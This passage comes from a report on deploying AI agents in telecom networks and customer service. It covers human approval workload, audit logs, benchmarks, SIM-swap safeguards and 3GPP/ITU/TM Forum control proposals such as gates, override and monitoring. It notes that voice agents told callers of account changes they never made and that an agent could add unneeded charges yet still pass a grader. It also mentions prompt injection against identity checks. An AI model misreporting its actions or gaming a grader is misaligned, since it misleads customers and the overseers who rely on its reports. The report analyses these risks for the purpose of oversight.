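A carrier could test its own reviewers by adding faulty changes to their queue and blocking those changes from execution even if reviewers approve them. The share of faulty changes approved would be better evidence of how well approval works at that carrier than any of these studies.

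### How many requests fit into a shift?

With three shifts a day, Alibaba's 2,377 routine and 202 harder anomalies a week come to about 123 per shift. If each one led to a request and a proper review took 10 minutes, an assumed figure, the work would take

$$123 \times 10 \text{ minutes} \approx 20.5 \text{ hours}$$

Approving every request would occupy at least three engineers full-time. A single engineer would have less than four minutes for each request, even without breaks or other duties. If only the 202 harder cases needed approval, there would be about 10 per shift, which would take roughly an hour and 40 minutes.

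Too many approval requests can lead people to turn off manual approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working with files. In 80 of them, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. An attacker could also exploit an engineer's fatigue by sending many harmless requests before a dangerous one.

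A carrier can watch for early signs of this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as many requests as before. It also recommends rotating staff and having them regularly work without AI, so they keep the skills to spot mistakes.

### The case for fewer approvals

Human approval is harder to defend because people made the errors that caused the outages at both AT&T and Rogers. Those outages show that human control can fail badly, but not whether an agent would have done better.

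Equipment vendors want people to approve policies more than individual actions. Nokia's Oguz Sunay, quoted in Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, would put human judgement at "the governance and approval layer" and leave routine decisions to agents. Wu (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, says that always relying on people is impractical because agents generate so much data so quickly. The NGMN Alliance adds that manual analysis and coordination between teams slow fault handling. None of these sources measures how much time approval takes.

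*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that an AI assistant cut investigation time from three hours to one while analysts supervised it and reversed unintended blocks. Much of the gain probably came from faster analysis, so these figures do not show how much time removing approval would save.

The strongest numbers come from Anthropic, whose automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, while testers blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This second comparison is weaker because users chose between manual approval and the automated check themselves, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also sells the product. It still recommends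 that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include many changes to a carrier's network.

The choice depends on whether approval prevents more harm than the delay causes. Ignoring the sound changes that reviewers reject, approval is worthwhile if

$$p \times q \times H > N \times W$$

Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, $q$ the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, and $H$ the user-minutes of service lost to one harmful action. $N$ is the number of users already without service, and $W$ is the wait for approval in minutes. Suppose 1% of proposals are harmful, the reviewer catches half of them, and a harmful action would disconnect 100,000 users for an hour. Approval then prevents an average loss of $pqH = 30{,}000$ user-minutes per proposal. If 1,000 users are offline, a 15-minute wait adds $NW = 15{,}000$ user-minutes of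 lost service, so approval is worthwhile. If 10,000 users are offline, the wait adds 150,000, and the agent should act without waiting for approval.

Waiting for approval of a planned change hardly affects customers, because nobody is offline. The case against approval is therefore weaker for planned changes like the one at Rogers than for urgent repairs.

### What a usable record holds

Suppose the agent moves traffic to the backup port, a radio site loses service, and an engineer who was not on duty has to find out why the next morning. To help her, Smith and Palin would have the agent record the alarm that started the work, the full exchange with the language model, the port's state before and after, the outcome, and whether a person had approved the action. They would keep these records for at least a year by default and bar the agent from making changes whenever it cannot write to the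 records.

Cui and colleagues add the versions of the model, prompt and documents to the record. Without them, someone reviewing the record could not tell whether the agent had relied on an outdated manual. The record should also keep the agent's draft separate from the executed command, because an engineer may have introduced the mistake while editing the draft.

For approved changes, a carrier should also store what the reviewer saw and when the request appeared. If the reviewer approved a 200-line change four seconds after the request appeared, the approval is weak evidence that anyone checked it.

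### TM Forum's zero-trust project

Zero trust is a security approach in which a system verifies every request, even one from inside its own network. TM Forum has applied it to agents in a project that covers identity, policy, observability and evidence. Only approved agents can operate, software checks each action against policy, and engineers can follow what happened and prove it afterwards.

Telefónica, Orange, Vodafone and Telstra sponsored the project, according to *Zero-Trust Agents for Autonomous Networks*, an account by the software supplier, Solo.io. Each agent receives an identity that other systems can verify. When one agent passes work to another, the system records the link, so an engineer can trace the final action back to the agent that requested it. A gateway checks each call to a tool or another agent.

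At a TM Forum event in Copenhagen in June 2026, the partners demonstrated an agent staying within its limits, the gateway blocking an agent that tried to reach data outside its area, and the system detecting and containing a hijacked agent. The project won an award at the event, but neither account gives the number of attacks the partners tried or the number of legitimate requests the system blocked.

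Such a system could help narrow the gap between claimed and provable trust. Developing Telecoms' *DTW26 Impressions* reports that TM Forum's chief executive also raised this gap at the event. But the system proves who acted and with what permission, not that the action was right. If an approved agent restarted six healthy base stations within its permissions, all three of the project's questions would still have satisfactory answers.

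## What must an agent get right when it deals with customers?

By November 2026, the best language models fixed about 99% of the simulated phone faults in the main telecom benchmark for customer service. The benchmark has no cases involving thieves, billing disputes or emergencies, where an agent can do a customer the most harm.

### How customer work differs from network work

A customer can give an agent wrong information, just as a router's error counter can, but a customer can also lie. A caller may misremember which plan she bought, blame the network for a setting on her own phone, or pretend to be someone else. The agent often has to rely on what the caller says, because no tool can show what a salesperson promised.

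Customer accounts also hold addresses, payment details and call records, which an agent can leak by answering the wrong person. Such a leak cannot be reversed the way a bad network setting can.

A customer service agent with write authority can change plans, bills and the SIM card tied to a phone number. *Agents of change*, a TM Forum report (Bushaus and Taaffe, 2025), contrasts older chatbots, which handle a billing problem in fixed steps, with agents that choose a remedy and could issue a refund themselves. An agent that misreads the refund policy may repeat the mistake on thousands of accounts.

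### A benchmark in which the customer must act too

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can talk a customer through a repair. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing the carrier's records. The customer, played by GPT-4.1, has 30 tools for actions on a simulated phone, such as reading the status bar or turning off airplane mode. To restore a traveller's mobile data, for example, the agent may have to enable roaming on the account and then get the customer to change a setting on the phone.

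The tasks cover lost service, missing mobile data and failed picture messages. Software combined small faults into 2,285 tasks, and the researchers chose 114 of them, each with two to nine faults. Some simulated customers are comfortable with phones, while others are modelled on a retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing. After the conversation, the grader checks the final state, such as whether the phone is connected.

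In 2025, GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher when it controlled the phone itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding another person. Success rates fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

Those scores are now history. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1%, equivalent to failing one task in 114.

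A single run does not show whether an agent would succeed again. Researchers therefore also report the chance that it passes a task in all of $k$ runs, averaged over the $N$ tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of passing task $i$ in one run. A task that the agent always solves adds 1 to the sum for any $k$. A task it solves half the time adds 0.5 when $k = 1$ but only about 0.06 when $k = 4$. The scores below are from *Rollout-Time Intervention* (October 2026).

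| Model | One run | Average of pass¹ to pass⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with extra training | 61.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.1% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 96.1% |

The trained Qwen3-8B passed only 31.6% of the tasks in all four runs, about half its single-run score. The stronger models' scores fell little by this measure, so inconsistency on these tasks is mostly a problem for weaker models. But a model with 9 billion parameters scores 92% without extra training, which suggests that the tasks have become too easy to tell good agents apart.

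Agents are still inconsistent on harder tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026), a benchmark of business workflows, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of tasks on one run but only 47.5% (241 tasks) on all twenty. It never solved 106 tasks, and it solved the remaining 160 or so on some runs but not others. A customer who called a carrier twice about a problem like these could get two different outcomes.

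### What a score of 99% leaves untested

The grader in the telecom tasks checks only whether the phone ends up working. An agent could add an unnecessary paid data top-up and still pass if no check covers the bill. The simulated carrier has only five plans, nine lines and four customers, so the agent never has to search hundreds of old tariffs.

Sierra, the customer-service AI company behind the benchmark, also has a harder benchmark set in banking, where an agent must search a large collection of documents and sometimes refuse a claim that contradicts policy. In March 2026, Sierra found that the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of those tasks on the first try and 9.3% in all four runs. Newer models may do much better, but the gap shows that a high telecom score was little evidence at the time that an agent could handle policy work.

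Simulated customers are another weakness of the benchmark. Barres and colleagues reviewed 50 telecom conversations and found that the simulated customer made a mistake in 16% of them, including 6% where the mistake made the task impossible. They also concede that the benchmark does not properly model the knowledge gap between experts and novices. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which examined the retail and airline tasks of the parent benchmark, concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

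Many customers call instead of typing. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three voice agents on the same telecom tasks. With background noise, varied accents and interruptions, the agents passed 18% to 40% of the tasks, compared with 90% for GPT-5 in text. Some agents also reported changes they had never made. In a retail task, one told the caller that it had updated her address when it had not called any tool.

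Voice agents are improving quickly. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best average score for voice agents across telecom, retail and airline tasks rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text agents.

An agent's performance also depends on the language it works in. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated the telecom, retail and airline tasks into five Asian languages. The average pass rate for three models fell from 62% in English to 51% when the conversation, tools, policies and records were all translated, and to 45% in Thai. English scores predicted the average pass rate in other languages well but predicted consistency less well. A carrier in Bangkok therefore needs to test its agent repeatedly in Thai.

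### What carriers have put into service

In a TM Forum survey from late 2024 and early 2025, 51% of carriers said they were putting generative chatbots into production. Cost is a strong motive, since Bushaus and Taaffe estimate that the industry spent about $90 billion on sales and service labour in 2024. Many of these chatbots only answer questions, and the survey does not show how many can change an account.

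Virgin Media O2 has started fairly cautiously. In September 2026, Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls* reported that the British carrier was trialling a voice agent on routine broadband faults, while customers who needed more help could still reach a person. Sierra, which developed the agent, has a benchmark that others can run, but a good score on it can't replace results from the carrier's own calls.

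Verizon's experience shows why the choice of measure matters. The company said in April 2025 that sales by its service staff had risen by nearly 40% with an assistant built on Google's models. In June 2026, Sohail reported in *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI Has Turned Live Chat* that poor AI replies in the carrier's live chat were frustrating customers. Both accounts can be true, because sales figures do not measure whether customers got their problems solved.

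Complaint totals are also hard to interpret. In October 2026, complaints to Canada's telecom ombudsman were up nearly 80% on the previous year, as customers struggled to reach their carriers, according to MobileSyrup's *Telecom complaints up nearly 80%, CCTS says* (2026). Understaffed call centres could cause such a rise as easily as chatbots could. To find out whether its agent helps, a carrier should ask customers a week later whether their problem is gone, and count repeat calls and reversed account changes.

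### A request for a new SIM

Suppose a caller says she has lost her phone and wants her number moved to a new SIM tonight. If she is a thief, this is SIM-swap fraud, and the move will give her the real owner's calls and texts, including the codes that banks and email services send to confirm a login. The carrier can return the number within minutes of learning about the fraud, but by then the thief may have emptied the owner's savings.

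Refusing a number's real owner also does harm. She cannot work or receive her bank codes, and her child's school cannot reach her. If someone stole the phone, the thief may still be using her number.

The agent should approve the request only if the expected harm from theft is smaller than the expected harm from refusal:

$$p \times H_{\text{theft}} < (1-p) \times H_{\text{refusal}}$$

If, hypothetically, a theft costs the customer $10,000 and a wrongful refusal costs her $100, the agent should approve a request only when it estimates the chance that the caller is a thief at below about 1%. A convincing story about a lost phone should barely change that estimate, because a thief can tell the same story.

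An identity check can greatly reduce the share of thieves among the callers a carrier accepts. Suppose 1% of callers are thieves, and 2% of thieves and 95% of owners pass the check. Then only about one in 4,700 callers who pass is a thief. But about 50 of every 1,000 callers are real owners who fail, and they need another way to prove who they are. A thief may also keep trying, and 30 independent attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. The carrier therefore has to count failed attempts across phone, chat and shops.

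| Step | Who or what should control it |
|---|---|
| Find out what happened and explain the options | The agent |
| Suspend the lost SIM | The agent, after a lighter check, because the owner can reverse it |
| Confirm the caller's identity | A separate identity service, or an employee who inspects documents |
| Look for an account lock, earlier failures or newly changed contact details | Fixed rules |
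| Warn the owner through contact details already on file | Software, automatically |
| Activate the new SIM | A system that accepts only a single-use approval from the identity check |

The model should receive only a pass or fail result from the check, so that it has no secret answers to reveal and neither a persuasive caller nor a prompt injection can make it issue an approval. The check also cannot rely on a text to the old number, because the owner may have lost her phone and a thief who has it could read the text.

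Spoken details are a poor way to verify a caller's identity. Ray and colleagues found that authentication was the main bottleneck for voice agents, which misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out. If an agent hears each character correctly 98% of the time, it gets a 20-character address right in about 67% of calls. Accepting near matches would help legitimate customers, but it would also make it easier for thieves to pass. A prompt in the carrier's app, opened on another device, avoids the problem.

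Regulators already require some of these steps. The FCC adopted rules in November 2023 that require US mobile carriers to authenticate customers securely before a SIM change, notify them before making the change, and offer a free account lock. Carriers must also hide protected account data from employees who take calls until the caller has authenticated, and this limit makes equal sense for a language model agent. The FCC postponed the July 2024 compliance date, so a carrier has to check which provisions apply to it. Australia has required stronger identity checks for SIM swaps and other high-risk transactions since 2022.

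### Duties that leave little room for error

If a caller can't reach emergency services, the agent should ask whether she is in danger before asking her to restart her phone. Software outside the model can check for words such as "ambulance" or "911", tell the caller to use another phone if someone needs help now, and bring in an employee. It will raise some false alarms, which take a few minutes of staff time. Troubleshooting can also create danger. For example, turning off Wi-Fi calling might fix one fault but leave people in a house with no mobile signal unable to call anyone.

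Vulnerable customers may need an exception to the usual procedure. In Britain, carriers must have policies for treating vulnerable customers fairly and must offer priority repairs to disabled customers who urgently need them. In the United States, the Safe Connections Act of 2022 lets survivors of domestic abuse separate their line from an abuser's account. An agent that routinely asks the account holder for permission could alert the abuser. The agent should pass such cases to trained employees at the first sign, without demanding proof.

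Prices are easier to get right. The agent can explain a tariff, but the billing system should supply the numbers and generate the written summary that the customer accepts. A carrier should expect to answer for its agent's mistakes. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare, and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said.

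Access to a person is becoming a legal right in some places. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that Californians can demand a human customer-service representative from 1 January 2027. The company must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a conversation within one business day. A language model agent should therefore be unable to refuse or delay the transfer. The representative also needs the authority to solve the problem, or the customer will have to wait again for someone who can.

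### From a complaint to a network ticket

A customer who has used up his data allowance may report that he has had no mobile data since yesterday and that "the mast must be down". A careless agent opens a ticket that reads "mast down, customer without data", recording his guess as a finding. The tests with mistaken tickets showed that a diagnostic agent may then blame something harmless in a healthy network. If it has write authority, it may restart a base station that was serving other customers.

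The customer-service agent should check the allowance, the account's status and any known outages before it opens a network ticket. For this customer, checking the allowance would have been enough. The ticket should record the customer's claim separately from what the tools measured.

When an agent handles many complaints, even a low error rate can lead to many needless repairs. If it handles 10,000 complaints a day and wrongly sends 2% of them to the network team, the 200 false-premise tickets could lead to 22 to 48 needless repairs at the false-diagnosis rates in FaulT-Bench. Many matching complaints also may not be independent evidence of a network fault, because one faulty phone update can produce hundreds of them.

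Opening too few tickets is also a problem. During a real outage, an agent that treats each call separately could ask hundreds of customers to restart their phones without telling the network team. Software should therefore group complaints by place, time and phone model as they arrive, and alert an engineer when a cluster appears, even if the agent has marked every call as resolved.

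## What have 3GPP, ITU, GSMA and other bodies specified?

No standards body has finished a specification that covers everything a carrier needs from an agent. Published standards mostly deal with intents, machine-learning models and access to interfaces. 3GPP is studying agents for the 6G core network and plans to finish in March 2027. Its members disagree about where the agents should run but agree in principle that a carrier must be able to overrule the AI or switch it off.

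### What each body can require

3GPP publishes technical specifications, which set requirements that equipment must meet if its vendor claims to follow the standard, and technical reports, which record studies and are not binding. Regional organisations, including ETSI in Europe, republish the specifications as their own standards. Carriers make the specifications binding by writing them into purchase contracts, and vendors follow them because phones and networks from different makers have to work together.

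Governments belong to the ITU, but its technical Recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. Most of ETSI's own standards are also voluntary. GSMA, TM Forum and the NGMN Alliance are industry associations, so their influence comes mainly from their members' buying power. GSMA has over 1,200 member companies, about 60% of them carriers, according to Kheirkhah's *Shaping the Future of Connectivity* (2026).

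### Network management: intents and models

In 3GPP, the SA5 group specifies how carriers manage their networks, and the SA2 group designs the core network. SA5's work is more relevant to the agents carriers use now, because most of these agents act through management systems.

SA5's specification TS 28.312 defines a structured form for intents. An intent that limits delay, for example, would name the service, the limit and the area where it applies. The system that receives the intent reports whether it is meeting the target, and can also report a conflict with another intent. This gives software a definite target to check, but the check cannot reveal that an agent has mistranslated the original request.

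Another SA5 specification, TS 28.105, covers managing machine-learning models. A management system can use it to request training, test a model, load it into the network and switch it on or off. This works well for a model that predicts traffic, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt and tools. If a carrier gives an agent a new tool that restarts routers, a record of the model alone would not show the change.

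3GPP has published a framework, CAPIF, that controls which programs may call an interface. Sharma and colleagues point out that CAPIF makes a yes-or-no decision at the moment of the call. A tool with valid permission would be allowed through even if its advice had been getting worse for a week.

These specifications come from work on 5G. 3GPP publishes its work in numbered releases, and *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025) describes how 3GPP began adding AI to the later 5G architecture in Release 18. Release 20 contains the 6G studies. The first 6G specifications will follow in Release 21, which runs from 2027 to 2029, according to Brown and Brown's *AI Native 6G System Architecture* (2026), a paper from the research firm Omdia.

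### Two designs for the 6G core

3GPP calls the programs that make up a core network "network functions". One registers phones, and another sets up data sessions. At a meeting in Dalian in May 2026, 3GPP's SA2 working group approved two designs for further study, both of which add agents to these functions. According to Ofinno, the other 3GPP groups it followed that month also agreed on a common starting point and left the harder design choices open.

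The table combines Kheirkhah's description of the designs with the lists of backers in ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core*.

| | Agents inside the core (variant 18.1) | Separate AI domain (variant 18.3) |
|---|---|---|
| What is new | Agent functions that interpret intents, make plans and call existing functions as tools | A separate area for all AI work, and a translator between it and the conventional core |
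| What stays | The existing functions, which also become tools | Conventional functions that behave predictably and contain no AI |
| Main difficulty | 3GPP built its methods for registering and finding functions for predictable software, not for agents | The two areas need new interfaces |
| Backers | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei, ZTE, CATT, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, HONOR, Futurewei, ETRI, LG Uplus, SK Telecom, IIT Bombay | Nokia, Ericsson, AT&T, T-Mobile US, Verizon, Deutsche Telekom, SoftBank, Qualcomm, Apple, Google, NVIDIA, SK Telecom |

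SK Telecom, a South Korean carrier, backs both. ABI Research sees commercial reasons for the split. The mostly Western group wants to upgrade its 5G cores gradually, without investing heavily or putting service at risk. A core built around agents would suit vendors that can supply networking, computing and AI together, an approach closer to the Chinese vendors' current strategies.

Suppose a hospital's application asks the network to keep the delay of a remote ultrasound scan below 15 milliseconds for the next hour. Shuang and Menghan (2026), in *Multiple Agents Collaboration in 6G Network*, describe the parts that each design would use. With agents inside the core, the request would go through these steps:

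1. An access function checks that the application may make such a request, then passes it to a planning agent.
2. The planner breaks the request into tasks, such as finding the right data session and raising its priority.
3. A governance function, which follows fixed rules, audits the plan and turns the agent's decisions into standard commands.
4. A bridging function authorises each call, and the existing functions carry it out while the planner monitors the result.

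If the AI domain is separate, the request enters it through a single entry point. Agents there interpret the request and make a plan, and the translator sends standard requests to the conventional functions. If the AI domain fails, those functions should still be able to register phones and connect calls.

Although their backers are rivals, both designs put a translation step between the agents and the existing functions. How freely an agent can combine those functions matters more for safety than the choice between the designs. One option under variant 18.1 would let agents build new procedures from smaller parts. Eight parts that could run in any order allow $8! = 40{,}320$ sequences, too many for a vendor to test each thoroughly. LG Electronics has proposed keeping dependent steps in order and falling back to the existing procedure if a new combination is not feasible. A carrier could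 avoid most of the problem by choosing another option in the study, which allows agents to call only the standard procedures.

The domain may also be less separate than its description implies. Brown and Brown list earlier proposals from several of its backers. Nokia's proposal would have let vendors optionally put agents inside conventional functions, and the proposal from Ericsson, T-Mobile US and Deutsche Telekom described those functions as AI-enabled. A carrier should therefore ask which functions contain AI before relying on the label. Even a function without AI will carry out a harmful request if the translator sends it in a valid form.

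Brown and Brown expected 3GPP to make critical decisions on the architecture at its plenary meetings in September. The study's report had reached draft version 0.9.0 by 21 September, according to EconoTimes' *Huawei Outlines AI-Native Core as 3GPP 6G Report Remains Draft* (2026). The architecture was still undecided on 20 October, when Tomás (2026), in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses*, reported that 3GPP was also considering a third approach, building AI into the existing functions. ABI Research thinks 3GPP will most likely specify both designs and let carriers choose. This would settle the dispute between the two camps, but a safety test written for one design might then not work on the other.

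### Guardrails in the drafts

SA2 has made more progress on control than on architecture. In May it approved a text, merged from 14 papers, on how carriers control AI in the core. The text contains three agreed principles and some unresolved notes. As Kheirkhah describes it, a carrier could configure or override the AI across the network, in a whole domain or in a single function. Every AI action on the network would have to pass a gate, whichever design the carrier uses. The carrier could also run the core without AI.

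This is the clearest statement of a mandatory gate from any of these bodies, but it is part of a study, so no vendor has to implement it yet. A carrier would also need a way to roll back the AI's changes, because switching off an agent that has moved 10,000 subscribers to the wrong network slice leaves them there.

The individual proposals give a better idea of what such a gate might do than the merged draft does. In February 2026, editors from Huawei, SK Telecom and Google merged 47 papers into 3GPP's *KI#18* (2026), a working draft that has not been agreed. Its sections on detailed procedures were still empty.

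Jio Platforms, an Indian company, has proposed a separate function that would check each plan against standards and the carrier's policies, then cryptographically sign those that pass. Network functions would reject any AI command without a signature, so an agent could not bypass the check. The signature should expire quickly because it can go out of date before the action. Jio already proposes an expiry time for AI predictions about routing, after which the core network returns to fixed rules.

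LG Uplus, Ewha and the research institute ETRI propose a gateway with four modes: manual, advisory, bounded autonomy and full autonomy. Depending on the mode, the gateway approves an agent's request, rejects it or holds it for a person. A carrier could then reduce an agent's authority by changing one setting outside the model, which is more reliable than rewriting the agent's prompt.

Google would hide tools from agents that lack permission to use them, so an agent that isn't allowed to restart a function would not find the restart tool when it searches. This makes accidents less likely, but the function itself should also reject the call in case the agent finds another route.

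SK Telecom proposes an incubation period in which a new AI function learns without handling customers' traffic. The function classifies its settings as low-impact or high-impact, and it may change the high-impact ones only after a separate validator confirms that it handles the low-impact ones stably. The incubation period is sensible, but because the function classifies its own settings, it could label a dangerous one low-impact. Success with low-impact settings is also weak evidence that the function can handle high-impact ones, as the Rogers outage showed.

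The companies also disagree about what should monitor the AI for problems. Some would have each function monitor itself, others would add a monitoring function to the core network, and another proposal would use the management systems that SA5 specifies. Self-monitoring is the weakest option, because a fault that impairs an agent's decisions may also impair its assessment of them.

### Identity for agents

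A related draft, 3GPP's *KI#19* (2026), covers agents on phones and in third-party applications. In several proposals, an agent on a phone requests an identifier from the core network, which may link it to the phone's own identity. The agent then registers its abilities so that other agents can find it, and the core authenticates the agent and either authorises or rejects it. An alternative approach handles these steps in an application layer that the carrier controls, without changing the core.

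Linking an agent to a phone shows which subscription the agent uses, but one phone may run both a banking agent and a travel agent, so each still needs its own identifier.

The draft proposes a translator to let outside agents use network services. It would turn messages in MCP or a similar protocol into the core's own commands. The other core functions would not have to understand the agent protocol, so a carrier could replace that protocol later without rebuilding the core.

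These identity proposals do little to help when a radio agent from one vendor asks a transport agent from another to move traffic. An Oracle paper in the other draft comes closer to addressing this case. It proposes that a central repository check each requester and issue a token, which the requester must present before using an agent. But a token alone does not solve the problem of delegated requests, because it does not show where a request started.

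### ITU and ETSI

The ITU's Recommendations on AI in networks cover how to build the systems more than how to show that they are safe. Recommendation Y.3172, from 2019, sets out an architecture for machine learning in networks, including a sandbox where a carrier can train and test models before using them on live traffic. In October 2025, an ITU study group approved Y.3222, which specifies the functions and architecture of a control entity for networks that combine fixed, mobile and satellite links. The entity is based on a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models.

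An ITU focus group is exploring networks with AI built into their control. Its proof-of-concept work covers systems that interpret intents, coordinate decisions among several agents and adjust the network in closed loops. Focus groups prepare ideas for the groups that write Recommendations, so their results aren't binding. The ITU's most useful contribution to testing so far may be its fault-diagnosis competition, where every leading entry did much worse on data it had not seen. A carrier could likewise test a vendor's agent on incidents the vendor has never had access to.

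ETSI's work on zero-touch management describes how closed loops can automate a network across several domains. Another ETSI group has published a reference architecture for AI-assisted management that includes some ideas about governance. ETSI has also published a report on a core network built from AI agents, which resembles the design the Chinese companies prefer in 3GPP. It is a group report, so it explains ideas and does not set requirements.

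ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI, TS 104 223 (2025), apply more directly to an agent. Among other things, they require developers and users to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs, test it before release, log its actions and keep people responsible for it. They cover AI in general, so they don't set a pass mark for a network agent. A carrier could still use them as a minimum for every agent it buys and add its own tests for network changes.

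### GSMA, NGMN and TM Forum

GSMA's Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap, from September 2024, helps a carrier assess how well it governs its use of AI in areas such as strategy, responsibilities, technical controls and suppliers. The carrier does the assessment itself and rates the company as a whole. A high rating could mean that someone is clearly responsible for AI, but it does not show that a particular agent is safe to connect to a router.

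GSMA published *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* in February 2026. According to Kheirkhah, who leads GSMA's work on 3GPP, 6G and AI, it concludes that existing agent frameworks are not yet ready for real-time, secure and reliable network operations, and that telecom agents need governance, coordination with each other, and service that continues when conditions change. These aims are reasonable, but a vendor could claim to meet most of them without running a test. GSMA's leaderboard tests models, but mainly for knowledge and reasoning rather than safe action.

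The NGMN Alliance states the carriers' conditions more firmly in its August 2026 publication. It considers automation with agents neither achievable nor sustainable without supporting software for governance, policy adherence, observability, operational safety, determinism and other needs. Determinism means that the same input always produces the same result. Language models often don't meet this condition, so carriers can more realistically require it of the gates, which should always give the same decision on the same change under the same conditions.

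IT Brief New Zealand reports that NGMN also calls for shared test environments and evidence about how agents behave. A shared environment would let carriers compare products on the same incidents. It would need to include healthy networks, as FaulT-Bench does.

TM Forum has moved from principles to a software design, the AI-native canvas. According to Brown and Brown, its main parts are a gateway that audits the use of AI models, applies automatic guardrails and controls costs; a registry of agents, tools and high-risk uses; and security software that evaluates each session and keeps a log that nobody can alter. TM Forum's zero-trust project has demonstrated several of the same ideas with agents, and its intent interface, TMF921, gives support systems a common way to exchange intents. A carrier still has to decide what the guardrails should block, because the design provides a place for the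 rules but doesn't include details of the carrier's network, such as which routers serve a hospital.

### Is there a shared measure of trust?

In July 2026, Sharma and colleagues claimed that no existing work gives vendors a common, formal way to see how far they can currently trust each other's tools. They reviewed SA5's specifications and found no object that records this level of trust. They found that ETSI's zero-touch architecture coordinates several domains but does not manage trust in the agents inside them. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications for open radio networks, covers the testing and monitoring of models, but the results stay with the local radio controller. Because Sharma and colleagues work for Ericsson and propose their own solution, their claim needs checking against other sources.

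The tool repository in 3GPP's 6G study is the most likely counterexample. According to Shuang and Menghan, it would record each tool's identifier, name, type, description, inputs and outputs. An agent could use these details to find and call a tool, but not to learn whether the tool's recommendations had recently become unreliable. Some companies have proposed registering AI models with figures for their accuracy. This is closer to a trust record if someone keeps the figures up to date, but it covers only models and is still a proposal.

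TM Forum's registry and zero-trust project can establish an agent or tool's existence, identity and permissions, but neither provides a common scale for how well it has behaved. NGMN's August call for trust mechanisms also suggests that carriers do not think they have a solution yet. The claim therefore holds in its narrow form, although many parts of a solution already exist.

A carrier does not need a standard to measure every tool on its own network, record the ratings in its registry and have a gate refuse calls to tools rated below a threshold. This works even if the vendors' agents cannot read the ratings. A standard would mainly save each carrier from inventing its own scale, and would let vendors warn each other sooner.

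### Standardise now or wait?

Eric Hardouin, who leads network research at Orange and sits on NGMN's board, warns against designing 6G around today's AI. In Fierce Network's *AI uncertainty and interoperability loom as 3GPP pushes 6G*, he says the biggest risk is rushing the specifications to meet the deadline, at the expense of quality. He also wants time to learn from 5G, because many carriers are only now deploying its full core. NGMN similarly calls for flexible standards in a report covered in Advanced Television's *AI uncertainty drives MNOs call for 6G flexibility* (2026). Brown and Brown add that AI still has little effect on carriers' services and revenue, so carriers have less reason to commit to a new core by 2030.

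By contrast, the NGMN Alliance's August publication says that automation with agents is feasible at scale only if standards let agents communicate. ABI Research compares the choice with the start of 5G, when many carriers launched new radio sites on their old cores and later faced a slow and difficult upgrade. Huawei, which sells the equipment that would replace today's fixed signalling, argues that this signalling may be too slow for services that use agents. EconoTimes notes that Huawei's performance figures are design goals, not operating results.

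Waiting for standards is risky because carriers are already using agents. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian went live in November 2025, but Hardouin expects 3GPP to complete the 6G specifications in March 2029 at the earliest. By then, each vendor may have its own log format and its own way of stopping an agent, and a carrier with five vendors would have to learn five emergency procedures.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the bodies treat controls separately from agent technology. Whatever model an agent uses, a carrier will need to identify it, limit its permissions, record its actions and be able to stop it. These controls could be standardised now for existing management systems, while agents' planning methods and the protocols they use to communicate with each other may change several times before 2029. SA2 has already taken this approach by agreeing on principles of carrier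 control while leaving the architecture open.

Agent protocols are the hardest to standardise, because products need a common protocol but one chosen early could become outdated. ABI Research sees no 3GPP deadline that would force agreement on MCP, A2A or their rivals, and advises carriers to demand vendor-neutral interfaces when they buy. However, *6G progress on multi agent collaboration*, an IETF presentation, suggests that 3GPP will decide in early 2027 whether to refer to the IETF's agent protocols. Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers* reports that ETSI has signed a letter of intent with Japanese and South Korean bodies to explore a global alliance for AI specifications, modelled on 3GPP. The alliance could reduce duplication if it takes over work from existing groups, but could otherwise add to it.

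### Which requirements are covered?

The table compares the bodies' work with the eight requirements for agents. "Specified" means a published standard addresses the requirement. "Partly" means the standard covers only some of the requirement or was not written for agents. "Draft" refers to 3GPP's unfinished study, "design" to TM Forum's software design and project, and "principle" to a stated aim or self-assessment without a test. A dash means none of the work described above sets a specific requirement.

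| Requirement | 3GPP, published | 3GPP, 6G core | ETSI | ITU | TM Forum | GSMA and NGMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
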